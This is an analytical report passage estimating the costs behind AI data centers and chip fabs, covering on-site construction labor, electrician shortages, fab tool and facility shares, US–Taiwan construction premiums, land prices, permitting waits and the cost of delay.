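| Budget line | Cost per gigawatt | Payroll share | Payroll | Payroll and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical systems | $4.2 billion | 27.6% | $1.16 billion | $1.49 billion |
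| Cooling | $2.2 billion | 30% | $0.66 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Building and sitework | $2.0 billion | 29% | $0.58 billion | $0.74 billion |
| Total | $8.4 billion | 29% | $2.40 billion | $3.08 billion |

This puts labor at 8% of the capital cost, nearly twice the result from Abilene's hours.

Most of the gap probably comes from equipment that contractors don't buy. The average electrical contractor wires houses, shops and offices, and buys fairly cheap materials for that work. The owner of a large data center often buys the expensive equipment directly. At Abilene, according to Larry Bernstein, the owner had equipment waiting on site for the electricians to install. The budget's electrical line includes the cost of that equipment, but the electrical contractor's receipts don't, so the payroll share shouldn't apply to it.

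How much equipment to exclude from the contractors' work is a matter of judgment. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that Vertiv, a large supplier of power and cooling equipment, has historically sold about $3.5 million of it per megawatt. If owners buy equipment directly at that rate, or $3.5 billion per gigawatt, contractors handle only $2.9 billion of the $6.4 billion for electrical systems and cooling. That lowers the labor estimate from $3.1 billion to $1.8 billion.

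Contractors' payrolls also include managers, estimators and office staff. In Hawaii, the wages of construction workers alone were 21% of the value of specialist work, compared with 29% for the whole payroll. Applying that ratio brings the cost of site workers down to $1.3 billion.

The two methods now roughly agree, but the agreement depends on the $3.5 billion, which is a guess. There are also errors in the other direction, since some of the budget's contingency money will end up as wages. The electrical and cooling lines may also be too small. IEC puts electrical systems at 40–45% of development costs, compared with 35% in the reference budget, and Qu and colleagues put mechanical systems at 22–33% of construction costs, compared with 18%. Larger lines would mean more labor only if the extra money paid for installation rather than equipment.

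A reasonable estimate for on-site labor is $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion per gigawatt, which is 3–5% of the total capital cost, including chips, and 11–15% of the cost of the facility alone. Because the facility lasts longer than the chips, labor makes up only 2–3% of the yearly capital cost.

### Electricians, pay premiums and shortages

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electricians work 30–40% of the construction hours on a data center, with the rest split among trades that include pipefitters, welders, equipment operators and laborers. If a build takes 24,000 hours per megawatt, electricians would work 7,200 to 9,600 of them. CSIS assumes only 1,800, which looks much too low for a conventional build.

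The evidence from Abilene itself is less clear. Rosendin, the electrical contractor, had about 1,800 craft workers there at the peak, roughly a fifth of the site's workforce, and its crews in West Texas came from 37 states. But a Rosendin subsidiary had built 60% of the electrical infrastructure elsewhere, which reduced the number of electricians needed on site.

Most reports put the pay premium at around 30%. The Skillit averages imply 32%, Tolomia gives up to 30%, and Bontigui and colleagues report that Crusoe, Abilene's developer, raised wages by 30% to attract workers. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene are leaving for sites that pay at least triple. 卜 adds that one local firm lost 42 electricians in a single day, but also that the triple figure was one electrician's own estimate. Some workers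 may earn that much, but the figure is a poor guide to the average.

Owners can afford such premiums because delay costs them much more. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that each month finished servers sit idle wastes at least $500,000 of chip depreciation per megawatt, or $0.5 billion per gigawatt. Three or four months of delay would therefore cost as much as all the labor on site. Home builders and other local businesses can't pay the same wages, and *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) reports that their costs are rising as a result.

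The developer QTS told Bontigui and colleagues that pressure on labor has raised construction costs by roughly 20–30% per megawatt, which is hard to reconcile with labor being only 14% of a facility's cost. At that share, a 30% pay rise would increase the total by only about 4%. Even a 20% increase in the total would make up a sixth of today's cost, which is more than the entire wage bill. Either the 14% share is too low, or QTS is also counting the cost of delays, rework and higher contractor margins. The second explanation seems likelier. If so, scarce labor can raise costs beyond what workers are paid.

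US construction firms had 298,000 unfilled jobs at the end of September 2026, or 3.4% of positions, up from 2.4% a year earlier, according to official data that 卜 reports. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimates that the industry needs 349,000 additional workers in 2026. That estimate covers all construction, not just data centers, and mostly reflects retirements. About a fifth of US electricians are over 55.

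Local shortages can be far worse. The union branch near Hyperion has 500 members, nearly all already working, and may have to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for the project, according to *The DATA CENTER Surge*, an article by the electricians' union IBEW. Workers can travel, as they did to Abilene, but this only helps while other regions have some to spare. New electricians need an apprenticeship of four to five years. Bontigui and colleagues expect that if each gigawatt keeps needing as much labor as it does today, a national shortage of electricians will emerge in 2027, with the worst gaps in states such as Texas and Ohio.

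### Why site labor counts as slow

That last condition matters most for a forecast, and the history of construction gives some reason to accept it. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2023) found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the materials and services it buys, here adjusted for inflation. Output per worker across the US economy rose strongly over the same period.

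Economists disagree about how much of this decline is real. Statisticians estimate the quantity of construction by dividing spending by a price index. If buildings get better and the index treats the improvement as a price rise, measured output and productivity will be too low. Goolsbee and Syverson avoided price indexes by counting homes built per worker, and found that housing productivity had also stagnated or fallen. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, led by Leo Sveikauskas, instead used price indexes for specific building types and found rising productivity in several of them, including industrial buildings. A data center is more like a factory than a house, so the housing evidence is less useful here than it first appears.

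Another problem is that prefabrication moves work from construction to manufacturing in the statistics, as when a contractor buys a finished electrical room instead of wiring one on site. Data centers could then need much less labor overall without any rise in measured construction productivity.

This shift is well under way. In Bontigui and colleagues' model of a 50-megawatt hall, moving the electrical and mechanical work into factories cuts the on-site hours for that work from 12,000 to 4,500 per megawatt, or 63%. Licensed electricians' hours fall by about 85%. Not all of this is labor saved, because factory workers now do much of the work for nearly the same pay ($33 an hour, compared with $34 in the field before overtime and premiums). The whole facility becomes only about 8% cheaper. Bontigui and colleagues think some labor is saved, because factory crews get more done per hour. The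 remaining factory labor belongs in the same category as the labor used to make purchased equipment.

Some work can't move to a factory. Crews still have to prepare the ground and pour the foundations, and most of the final testing has to happen on site, where the grid supply, generators and batteries first run together. Some operators and contractors complain that factory-built units have been unreliable, and repairs bring field crews back to the site.

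Moving 7,500 hours of work per megawatt off site would cut a total of 24,000 hours by less than a third, leaving more than 8,000 worker-years per gigawatt on site. The saving at Abilene would be smaller, because its 24,000 hours already exclude the factory work that produced most of its electrical infrastructure.

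## Breaking down the cost of a chip factory

AI chips are the largest single expense in a data center, and making many more of them requires new fabs. The capital cost of a fab is split between process tools, the machines that build up circuits on silicon wafers, and the facility. The facility is everything else, including the building, the land, the fees and the systems that supply the tools with air, water, gas and power.

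A large new fab costs more than $20 billion, according to Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. He told an industry conference that the facility accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of that and that construction takes 30 million to 40 million hours of work, the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported.

### Tools, building and land

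If the total is exactly $20 billion, the facility's share is 20–30%. The business news site Quartz gives the same range, based on an analysis by the blog Construction Physics. But Blaschitz's total is a minimum, and in Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* he puts equipment at over 80%, which leaves less than 20% for the facility. At that share, a fab with a $5 billion facility would cost more than $25 billion in total. The share also depends on location, because construction costs vary between countries much more than tool prices do.

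Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, make up about 20% of the cost of a fab, according to Quartz. The newest model from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates this market, costs about $380 million. Etching and deposition tools, which remove and add thin layers of material, account for 40–50% of equipment spending. Close to two thirds of spending on the facility itself goes to what builders call services, such as ventilation, exhaust and water systems, compared with less than 20% for a single-family home.

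Land is a tiny part of the cost of a fab. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has agreed to pay $197 million for a site in Arizona that could hold at least five more fabs, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). That is at most $39 million per fab, or 0.2% of a fab's $20 billion cost, compared with about 2% for land in the data center budget.

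The table applies these shares to a $20 billion fab whose facility costs $5 billion. It includes design fees, permit fees and insurance in the same line as the structure because none of these sources lists them separately.

| Item | Cost | Share of facility | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography tools | $4.0 billion | – | 20% |
| Etching and deposition tools | $6.8 billion | – | 34% |
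| Other process tools | $4.2 billion | – | 21% |
| Air, water, gas and electrical systems | $3.3 billion | 67% | 17% |
| Structure, cleanroom shell, site works and fees | $1.6 billion | 33% | 8% |
| Land | $0.04 billion | under 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | $20.0 billion | 100% | 100% |

Fabs for older chips have cheaper tools. The McKinsey Global Institute modelled a Taiwanese fab for 28-nanometer chips, which were the most advanced more than a decade ago, and spread all costs over the fab's lifetime. Equipment makes up about 35% of the cost of production, materials 25% and construction 10–15%. Construction is therefore 22–30% of the combined cost of equipment and construction.

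Labor to run the fab accounts for less than 10% of the cost in the same model. Hutcheson, in *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the research firm TechInsights, puts labor below 2% of the cost of a wafer because modern fabs are so automated. So, as with data centers, most of the on-site labor is needed to build the fab rather than run it.

### Why the building is expensive

The fab that Blaschitz described contains 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete. At assumed prices of $1,000 a ton and $200 a cubic yard, these would cost about $240 million, only 5% of the cost of a $5 billion facility. Most of the money goes to keeping the building still and clean, and to supplying the tools.

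Lithography tools print features a few nanometers (billionths of a meter) apart, so a slight tremor can ruin a wafer. A strict standard called VC-E limits floor vibration to 3.12 micrometers per second, according to Quartz. At that speed, moving one millimeter would take more than five minutes. Silicon Saxony's *Modern gigafabs cost five to 20 billion dollars* explains that a passing truck or a basement pump can shake the floor too much. Builders therefore often drive piles dozens of feet down to bedrock and use joints and springs to separate the cleanroom from the rest of the building. They also leave out columns to make better use of the cleanroom floor, and this makes the structure more expensive.

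Even people walking around the cleanroom cause vibration. STRUCTURE magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design* recommends putting large utility equipment in a separate building, hanging pipes on springs and standing each tool on a special base.

Clean air is the next big expense. The most advanced fabs meet the ISO Class 1 standard, which allows at most ten virus-sized particles per cubic meter of air. This requires powerful fans to keep the air moving through filters that often cover the entire ceiling. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a four-level building in which three levels support the cleanroom.

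The tools also need many pipes and cables. Blaschitz's fab has 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or 100,000 in total. (Semiconductor Digest gives the total as "over 50,000", which is too low if its other numbers are right.) Some connections bring in electricity, gases, chemicals and ultrapure water, and others carry away heat, exhaust and waste. Most of the pipes run through a level under the cleanroom called the subfab, because they would get in the way of the air supply if they ran overhead.

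Some of this work has to be repeated. Chip designs change every few years, and the owner brings in new tools with a new layout, according to AZ Big Media's *Cleanroom construction mirrors semiconductor growth*. Pipefitters and electricians then have to connect the new tools, so the hours spent on the original building understate the labor a fab needs over its life.

Finally, owners pay for backup systems because a power cut or a missing gas can ruin millions of euros' worth of wafers, and restarting the tools may take weeks or months. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries built two small power plants at its Dresden site for additional protection.

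### Construction costs in the United States and Taiwan

Blaschitz told the conference that constructing a fab costs twice as much in the West as in Taiwan. The tools cost about the same everywhere because a few suppliers sell them worldwide, so the gap in total cost is much smaller than the gap in construction cost.

Suppose a fab in Taiwan costs $20 billion, with $16 billion for tools and $4 billion for the facility. In the United States the tools still cost $16 billion, but the facility costs $8 billion. The total is $24 billion, or 20% more. In general, the percentage gap in total cost is the facility's share in Taiwan multiplied by the construction premium:

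20% × 100% = 20%

Exyte also puts the overall gap at about 20%, but says construction is "at least 50 percent more expensive" in the West. With equipment at 80% of the cost, a 50% premium on construction would add only 10% to the total. Exyte's overall figure therefore makes sense only if construction costs roughly twice as much in the West.

The facility makes up 20% of the total cost of a fab in Taiwan and 33% of the cost of the same fab in the United States, which helps explain why published estimates disagree. The US figure is close to that of Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas. According to Quartz, Samsung has committed at least $17 billion to the project, including $6 billion for construction, so the facility's share is about 35%.

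TSMC's estimate of the US premium is much higher. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, put US construction costs at four to five times those in Taiwan, according to ChinaTechNews' *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand* (2026). The table shows how different premiums would affect the example.

| US construction cost relative to Taiwan | US facility | US total | Gap in total cost | Facility's share in the US |
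|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $6 billion | $22 billion | 10% | 27% |
| 2 times | $8 billion | $24 billion | 20% | 33% |
| 4.5 times | $18 billion | $34 billion | 70% | 53% |

Huang's estimate is hard to reconcile with TSMC's own plans. The company intends to spend $265 billion in Arizona on a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants, plus a research center, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). That is about $22 billion per plant, well below $34 billion, although cheaper packaging plants bring down the average.

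Huang may have had TSMC's first Arizona fab in mind. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the first fab at a new site, with a new and unskilled workforce, costs 150% of the usual amount. If that includes the tools, the facility in the example would have to cost 3.5 times as much as in Taiwan, which is close to Huang's figure. For later fabs at an established site, it is better to assume that the facility costs twice as much as in Taiwan. The McKinsey Global Institute also finds that construction costs at least twice as much in the United States and Europe as in Taiwan.

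Wages are only one reason for the premium. The institute found that construction workers in Asia get more done, largely because they work longer hours, and that stricter regulation in the West can force companies to use more expensive designs. Permits affect construction costs less, partly because officials can review them while building goes on. Taiwanese crews also work around the clock, which helps them finish in about half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*.

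Blaschitz gives much of the credit to experience. He says Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details that Western builders need, because crews there do the same work every day. American builders had little chance to gain that experience. According to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*, written near the start of the current building boom, the United States had gone more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction.

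Whether site labor is a slow input depends partly on how much of Taiwan's advantage comes from experience. If much of it does, American crews could become considerably more productive by building one fab after another, without robots or better AI. But this would be a one-time gain, and Taiwan has already made most of it.

### What 30 to 40 million hours of work cost

At $70 to $100 an hour, 30 million to 40 million hours of work cost $2.1 billion to $4 billion, or 10–20% of a $20 billion fab. The top of this range doesn't fit the facility budget that Blaschitz gave. A $4 billion wage bill would use up all of a $4 billion budget and two thirds of a $6 billion one, and the budget also has to cover pumps, chillers, filters, pipes, 5,600 miles of cable and the contractors' profit.

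In the data center estimate, payroll and benefits came to about 37% of what specialist contractors charge. If the same share applies here, a facility costing $4 billion to $6 billion includes $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion of labor. Dividing the lower labor cost by 30 million hours and the higher one by 40 million gives $49 to $55 an hour. This is too low for an American crew and too high for a Taiwanese one, so Blaschitz's figures may describe a typical fab rather than one in a particular country.

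A labor rate of $70 to $80 an hour is realistic for the United States, because fabs employ many of the same trades as data centers, where labor costs about $69 an hour on average and $81 for an electrician. A rate of $100 is closer to what a contractor might bill, which also covers supervision, equipment and profit.

Taiwan's rate is less certain. Hutcheson puts the difference in labor costs between the United States and Taiwan at roughly 200%. If this means that American labor costs three times as much, and if it applies to construction workers as well as fab staff, an hour of labor in Taiwan costs about $23. The German rate in the table is an assumed value between the other two. The shares use the total costs from the earlier example, $20 billion in Taiwan and $24 billion in the West.

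| Location | Cost per hour | Cost of 30–40 million hours | Share of facility | Share of capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $70–80 | $2.1–3.2 billion | 26–40% | 9–13% |
| Germany | $50 (assumed) | $1.5–2.0 billion | 19–25% | 6–8% |
| Taiwan | $23 | $0.7–0.9 billion | 17–23% | 3–5% |

With the facility at $8 billion rather than $4 billion to $6 billion, the US wage bill is now consistent with the 37% that contractors normally spend on labor. Only the very top of the range is still slightly above that, so 9–12% of the total is a reasonable estimate for labor. That is about two to three times labor's share in a US data center. Taiwan's true share may be lower than the table shows, since its more experienced crews probably need fewer hours.

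In this example, higher pay accounts for $1.8 billion of the $4 billion in extra construction costs, or a little under half. At 35 million hours, labor costs $2.6 billion in the United States (at $75 an hour) and $0.8 billion in Taiwan.

The estimate depends on Exyte's count of hours, which we can compare with Intel's figures for a typical fab. Intel says such a fab has 1,200 tools, costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years. If the crew averages half that size over the project, the work comes to 18 million to 30 million hours, or 15,000 to 25,000 per tool, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 in Exyte's figures. Labor would be a larger share of the cost of Intel's fab, however, because that fab costs only half as much.

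Micron, the largest US maker of memory chips, plans four fabs in Clay, New York, and expects up to 4,200 workers a day at peak, according to ConstructConnect. Construction will continue until 2041. Even if 4,200 people worked there for all 15 years, at 2,000 hours a year each, they would work only 126 million hours, or about 32 million per fab. The actual number should be lower, which suggests that the upper end of Exyte's range is too high for these fabs.

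TSMC's job figures are less helpful because it is unclear how long each job would last. The company expected a $100 billion expansion in Arizona to create 40,000 construction jobs over four years, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). At $75 an hour, labor would be 6% of the investment if each job lasted one year and 24% if each lasted all four.

### Buildings first, tools later

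A chipmaker's yearly spending can give a misleading picture of what a fab costs, because the building comes before the tools. TSMC's Arizona site has fabs at different stages. The first has been producing chips since late 2024. The second was due to start receiving tools in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, while crews were already preparing the ground for the fourth (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC broke ground on a fifth phase on December 4, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*).

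Micron's budget shows how much this timing matters. Construction made up about a third of its capital spending in fiscal 2026, and management expects it to reach nearly half in 2027, according to an article on a Chinese financial site (李 2026, *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房*). Until 2024, most of the money went to equipment.

Total spending is also rising quickly. In March 2026 Micron expected to spend more than $25 billion that fiscal year, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By October it was planning more than $50 billion for the following year, according to 中财网's *美光上调资本开支至500亿 洁净室建设加速落地* (2026). Construction spending would therefore roughly triple, from about $8 billion to nearly $25 billion, while equipment spending would rise by about half.

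Construction's share of a company's yearly budget can differ from its share of a fab's cost, because spending on the building comes before spending on tools. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on a facility over two years and then $16 billion on tools over the next two. Construction is 33% of the fab's cost, but it is 100% of the company's spending in the first two years and 0% in the next two. A company that is expanding quickly has many projects in the early stage, which raises construction's share of its yearly budget. A budget that is half construction therefore doesn't mean that buildings are half the cost of a memory fab.

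Micron plans to finish the buildings first and then install tools as customers need them. Its chief financial officer explained that new sites take a long time to prepare and that long-term contracts have made demand easier to predict (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%*). In the production loop, a shortage of construction workers could therefore delay output well before the company has spent most of the money, since the tools can't run without a cleanroom.

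### Memory fabs and packaging plants

Memory fabs have much the same kinds of buildings and tools as processor fabs, but in different proportions. Memory makers use the most advanced lithography for fewer layers of each chip, so they need fewer of the most expensive machines. Micron's $100 billion plan in New York is for four fabs, each with 600,000 square feet of cleanroom. That comes to $25 billion per fab, or about $42,000 per square foot of cleanroom. The fab Blaschitz described has 430,000 square feet of cleanroom and costs at least $47,000 per square foot. The facility may therefore be a slightly larger share of a memory fab's cost, but this comparison is rough because the New York project will take so long to build.

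Memory for AI also needs more factory space and labor per bit as it improves because, according to 李, newer generations of high-bandwidth memory use more wafers to store the same amount of data. A data center, by contrast, gets more computing from the same building as chips improve. Micron expects the memory industry's output, measured in bits, to grow by only a little over 20% a year in 2027 and 2028, despite the surge in spending.

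Micron and TSMC are both adding advanced packaging plants, which join finished processors and memory into a single AI chip. Micron's plant in Singapore, which will package high-bandwidth memory, is ahead of schedule and should start production in early 2027, according to 中财网. TSMC has begun preparatory work on its first packaging plant in Arizona.

The connections between chips are much larger than the circuits inside them, so a packaging plant doesn't need the most advanced lithography machines and can tolerate more dust and vibration. Both the tools and the facility should therefore be cheaper than in a fab, but the facility's share of the total cost could still be higher. If the tools cost a third as much as in the US example and the facility half as much (both invented figures), the facility's share would be 43% instead of 33%.

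## Land, approvals and soft costs: small sums and long waits

Land makes up about 2% of a data center's capital cost and 0.2% of a fab's, and none of the published budgets lists permit fees separately. Yet developers pay several times the old price for a plot with a power connection. The main burden of an approval is the time it takes, which barely shows up in a budget.

A cost share includes the full price of land. It also includes permit fees and the pay of the lawyers, engineers and consultants who obtain the permits, but only as part of soft costs, which also cover design, management, insurance and contingency. The reference budget allots $2.8 billion per gigawatt of server power to fees, contingency and other items. Professional services would make up $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion of this, based on McKinsey's range of 5–10% of the facility cost, and most of that probably pays for design.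 Assuming a quarter of the spending on professional services goes to approvals, they account for less than 1% of the capital cost.

Delays add to a project's cost mainly through interest on money already spent. A developer waiting for permission to start building has usually bought little except the land. At 8% a year, the interest on $0.84 billion of land is $67 million, so a year's wait adds less than 0.2% to the capital cost.

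### Why land with power costs more

Land for US data centers cost an average of $244,000 an acre in 2024, and prices for plots of at least 50 acres had risen 23% in a year, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures reported by Tolomia. In two Northern Virginia counties with many data centers, land that once sold for $300,000 an acre now costs $2 million to $3 million or more. Assuming a campus uses 500 acres per gigawatt, its land costs about $120 million per gigawatt at the average price, or 0.3% of the capital cost. At the prices in those two counties, it costs $1 billion to $1.5 billion per gigawatt, or 3–4%.

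Much of the difference in price comes from permissions attached to the land. If one of two neighboring fields comes with a utility's agreement to supply a gigawatt of power, a developer who buys the other has to apply for a connection and wait, perhaps for years. Buyers will bid up the field with the agreement until the extra price matches what the wait would cost them. This explains the widening price gap that Cushman & Wakefield describes between sites with and without power. Zoning consent raises the price of a plot in the same way.

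In Salt Lake County, plots have gone from $50,000 an acre to nearly $400,000, almost entirely because of demand from data centers, so the premium is about seven eighths of the current price. The same share of the reference budget's land line would be $0.7 billion. Some of that pays for other advantages, such as fiber-optic routes or nearby customers. But if utilities could connect any field within a few months, much of what data centers spend on land would disappear.

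### Approvals for a data center

A developer usually starts with the power supply, because it takes the longest. Waits of two to four years for a grid connection are now common in the main US markets, according to the property firm CBRE, cited in Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* (2026). The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, agrees with the developer on who pays for upgrades, and then builds them. Part of the wait is therefore for construction and scarce equipment such as transformers, rather than for a decision.

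Zoning comes next. If local rules don't already allow a data center on the site, the city or county has to rezone the land or grant a special permit, normally after public hearings. State officials review rainwater runoff from the building site and air pollution from backup generators and any gas turbines. Building permits usually come last. Tolomia reports that permits for a new data center typically take 6 to 18 months, and sometimes more than two years.

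| Approval | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility or regional grid operator | 2–4 years in the main markets |
| Zoning consent | City or county | Part of the 6–18 months for permits |
| Federal environmental review, if the project involves federal money, land or permits | Federal agency | Legal limit of 1 year for a short review, 2 years for a full one |
| Air permit | Usually a state agency | Legal limit of 1 year for a major source of pollution |
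| Stormwater and building permits | State, city or county | Part of the 6–18 months for permits |

These waits overlap, because a developer can apply for permits while the utility studies the connection. The total wait is close to the longest single wait, so a faster building permit saves no time if the site still has no power.

In October 2025, the law firm Foley & Lardner surveyed 105 people in the data center industry, and 48% said that deals most often stall at the permitting stage (Farris, Conrad and colleagues, *2026 Data Center Development Report*, 2026). The same percentage named energy supply as one of the greatest obstacles. Among the 36 developers surveyed, 53% named permits. Only 8% of all respondents chose community opposition, a figure that already looks out of date.

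### What regulators and voters have changed

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, has tried to shorten the wait for power. In June 2026 it issued orders that could lead to new rules for connecting data centers, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). The orders did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

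Federal power over these connections has limits. In October FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, the grid operator for Northern Virginia and much of the eastern United States, partly because the plan intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could shorten the paperwork considerably, but utilities would still need time to build the lines and substations.

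Federal environmental reviews matter less because many data centers on private land don't need them. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to speed up the reviews that remain, but it doesn't bind county zoning boards.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York has started the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, according to a source cited in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the state had audited every data center seeking a grid connection (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). He extended the halt to environmental permits in September (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

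The Texas halt has been incomplete. Two campaign groups counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered it (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The state's environmental agency later suspended stormwater approvals for data centers but seemed to keep certifying their air emissions as before (Larned, 2026, *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*).

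Local resistance is much more widespread. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers by October 2026 (Scripps News, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). In California, local governments have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June (Ortiz, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, 2026). Voters across the country had decided 47 local ballot measures by early November and favored tighter controls in 46 of them (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026).

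*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a count by Relae that found opposition stopped 16 US projects in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae puts the lost investment at $64 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 1.7 gigawatts of server power, or about 5 gigawatts if the $64 billion excludes IT equipment.

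### Approvals for a fab

A fab needs similar approvals, plus permits for its wastewater and hazardous chemicals. A federal subsidy can also trigger a federal environmental review, although a 2024 law exempted many fabs funded under the CHIPS Act, the main US subsidy program for chip factories.

A large fab takes about 38 months to go from permits and design to the start of production in the United States, 34 in Europe, 23 in Singapore and Malaysia, and 19 in Taiwan, according to a comparison by Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz reported in TrendForce's *Building a Fab in the U.S. Reportedly Costs Double* (2025). The article attributes the longer Western times mainly to slow permits and to crews that can't work around the clock. It doesn't separate the two effects, so permits probably account for much less than the full 19-month gap between the United States and Taiwan.

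The interest cost of this gap is modest, because the most expensive tools arrive late in the project. Suppose the owner pays for the $8 billion facility in the earlier US example evenly over 38 months instead of 19. The average dollar is outstanding for 9.5 months longer, which costs about $0.6 billion at 10% a year, or less than 3% of the fab's $24 billion total. When AI chips are scarce, 19 months of lost production could easily be worth more than that.

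### How much a year's delay costs

Rental prices for AI servers give a first estimate of the cost of delay. In October 2025 the cheapest of three cloud companies listed a rack of 72 Nvidia chips at $756 an hour, or $6.6 million a year, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. The rack and its share of the facility cost $4.5 million. That includes $120,000 for land, about the same as a week's rent for the rack. After $190,000 in running costs is subtracted, a year's delay would mean losing $6.4 million in rental income, well above the price of the rack and its share of the facility.

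This estimate is much too high, because large customers negotiate discounts and some chips are always idle or broken. Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge these problems but don't quantify them. If customers pay half the list price and the rack is rented 80% of the time, it brings in $2.65 million a year, or $2.46 million after running costs.

The loss also depends on when the delay happens. An owner who is still waiting for permission to build has probably not bought the chips, so the delay also saves a year's capital costs. Using Epoch AI's factors of 0.24 for IT equipment and 0.13 for facilities, those costs are $0.92 million a year for a $3 million rack and $1.5 million in facilities, which reduces the loss to $1.54 million. If the chips have already arrived but the building has no power, the loss stays at $2.46 million.

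Some of the income is also postponed rather than lost, because a site that opens a year late can close a year late. If it earns a constant yearly profit *S* for *N* years and investors expect a return of *r*, a one-year delay reduces the present value of the profits by

*S* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*N*) ÷ (1 + *r*)

For 15 years at 10%, this is 0.69 times one year's profit, or $1.07 million.

| Corrections included | Cost of a one-year delay per rack | Share of capital cost | Multiple of land cost |
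|---|---|---|---|
| None (list price) | $6.43 million | 143% | 54 |
| Discounts and idle time | $2.46 million | 55% | 20 |
| Also, chips and facility not yet bought | $1.54 million | 34% | 13 |
| Also, profits postponed | $1.07 million | 24% | 9 |

The last correction assumes that computing will be as profitable in 15 years as it is now. If the current shortage ends sooner, a site that opens late misses one of its most profitable years and can't make up for it at the end, so $1.54 million is the better figure.

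Both results depend heavily on rents. If contracts cost a third of the list price instead of half, the loss before the last correction falls to about $0.7 million, or 15% of the capital cost. If rents barely covered costs, a delay before construction would cost the owner almost nothing.

The rise in Northern Virginia land prices adds $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion to the cost of a 500-acre site. With about 6,200 racks per gigawatt, a year's delay costs between $6.6 billion and $9.6 billion, so the higher land price is worth paying if it lets the site open one to three months sooner.

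A company that knew its needs years ahead could apply for approvals early and lose little more than the interest on its land. AI companies find it difficult to predict their needs that far ahead. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that after two years in which demand grew by around 1,000% a year, forecasting the next year was nearly impossible.

### Choosing a power supply by speed

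*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses rental prices to compare ways of powering a data center. It models a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which needs up to about 131 megawatts, in 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The site can connect to the grid, burn gas in its own power plant, or use solar panels and batteries. The off-grid designs must meet its full demand for at least 99% of the hours in a year.

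For each option, Newkirk and colleagues add up the costs of building and running the power supply. They add $2.40 for every hour each chip sits idle before the site opens, based on the rental price of an H100. They then divide the total by the electricity supplied over the project's life, discounting both future costs and future electricity at 7% a year, to get a cost per kilowatt-hour that accounts for speed.

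In the model, solar power with batteries takes two years to build, a gas plant about four years, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending on the region. The grid is generally cheapest if the cost of lost computing time is left out. When that cost is included, a solar design that avoids converting direct current to alternating current is cheapest in 85% of locations, and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants take three years instead of about four, solar is cheapest in about 55% of locations, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

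Speed matters because the chips are worth far more than the electricity they use. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for a year loses $2.1 billion in rent at $2.40 per chip per hour. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about 0.9 kilowatts on average, so each unused kilowatt-hour means about $2.60 in lost rent. Solar power for the same site in West Texas costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour. The price of land hardly affects the results. It would have to rise sixfold to matter as much as battery maintenance costs.

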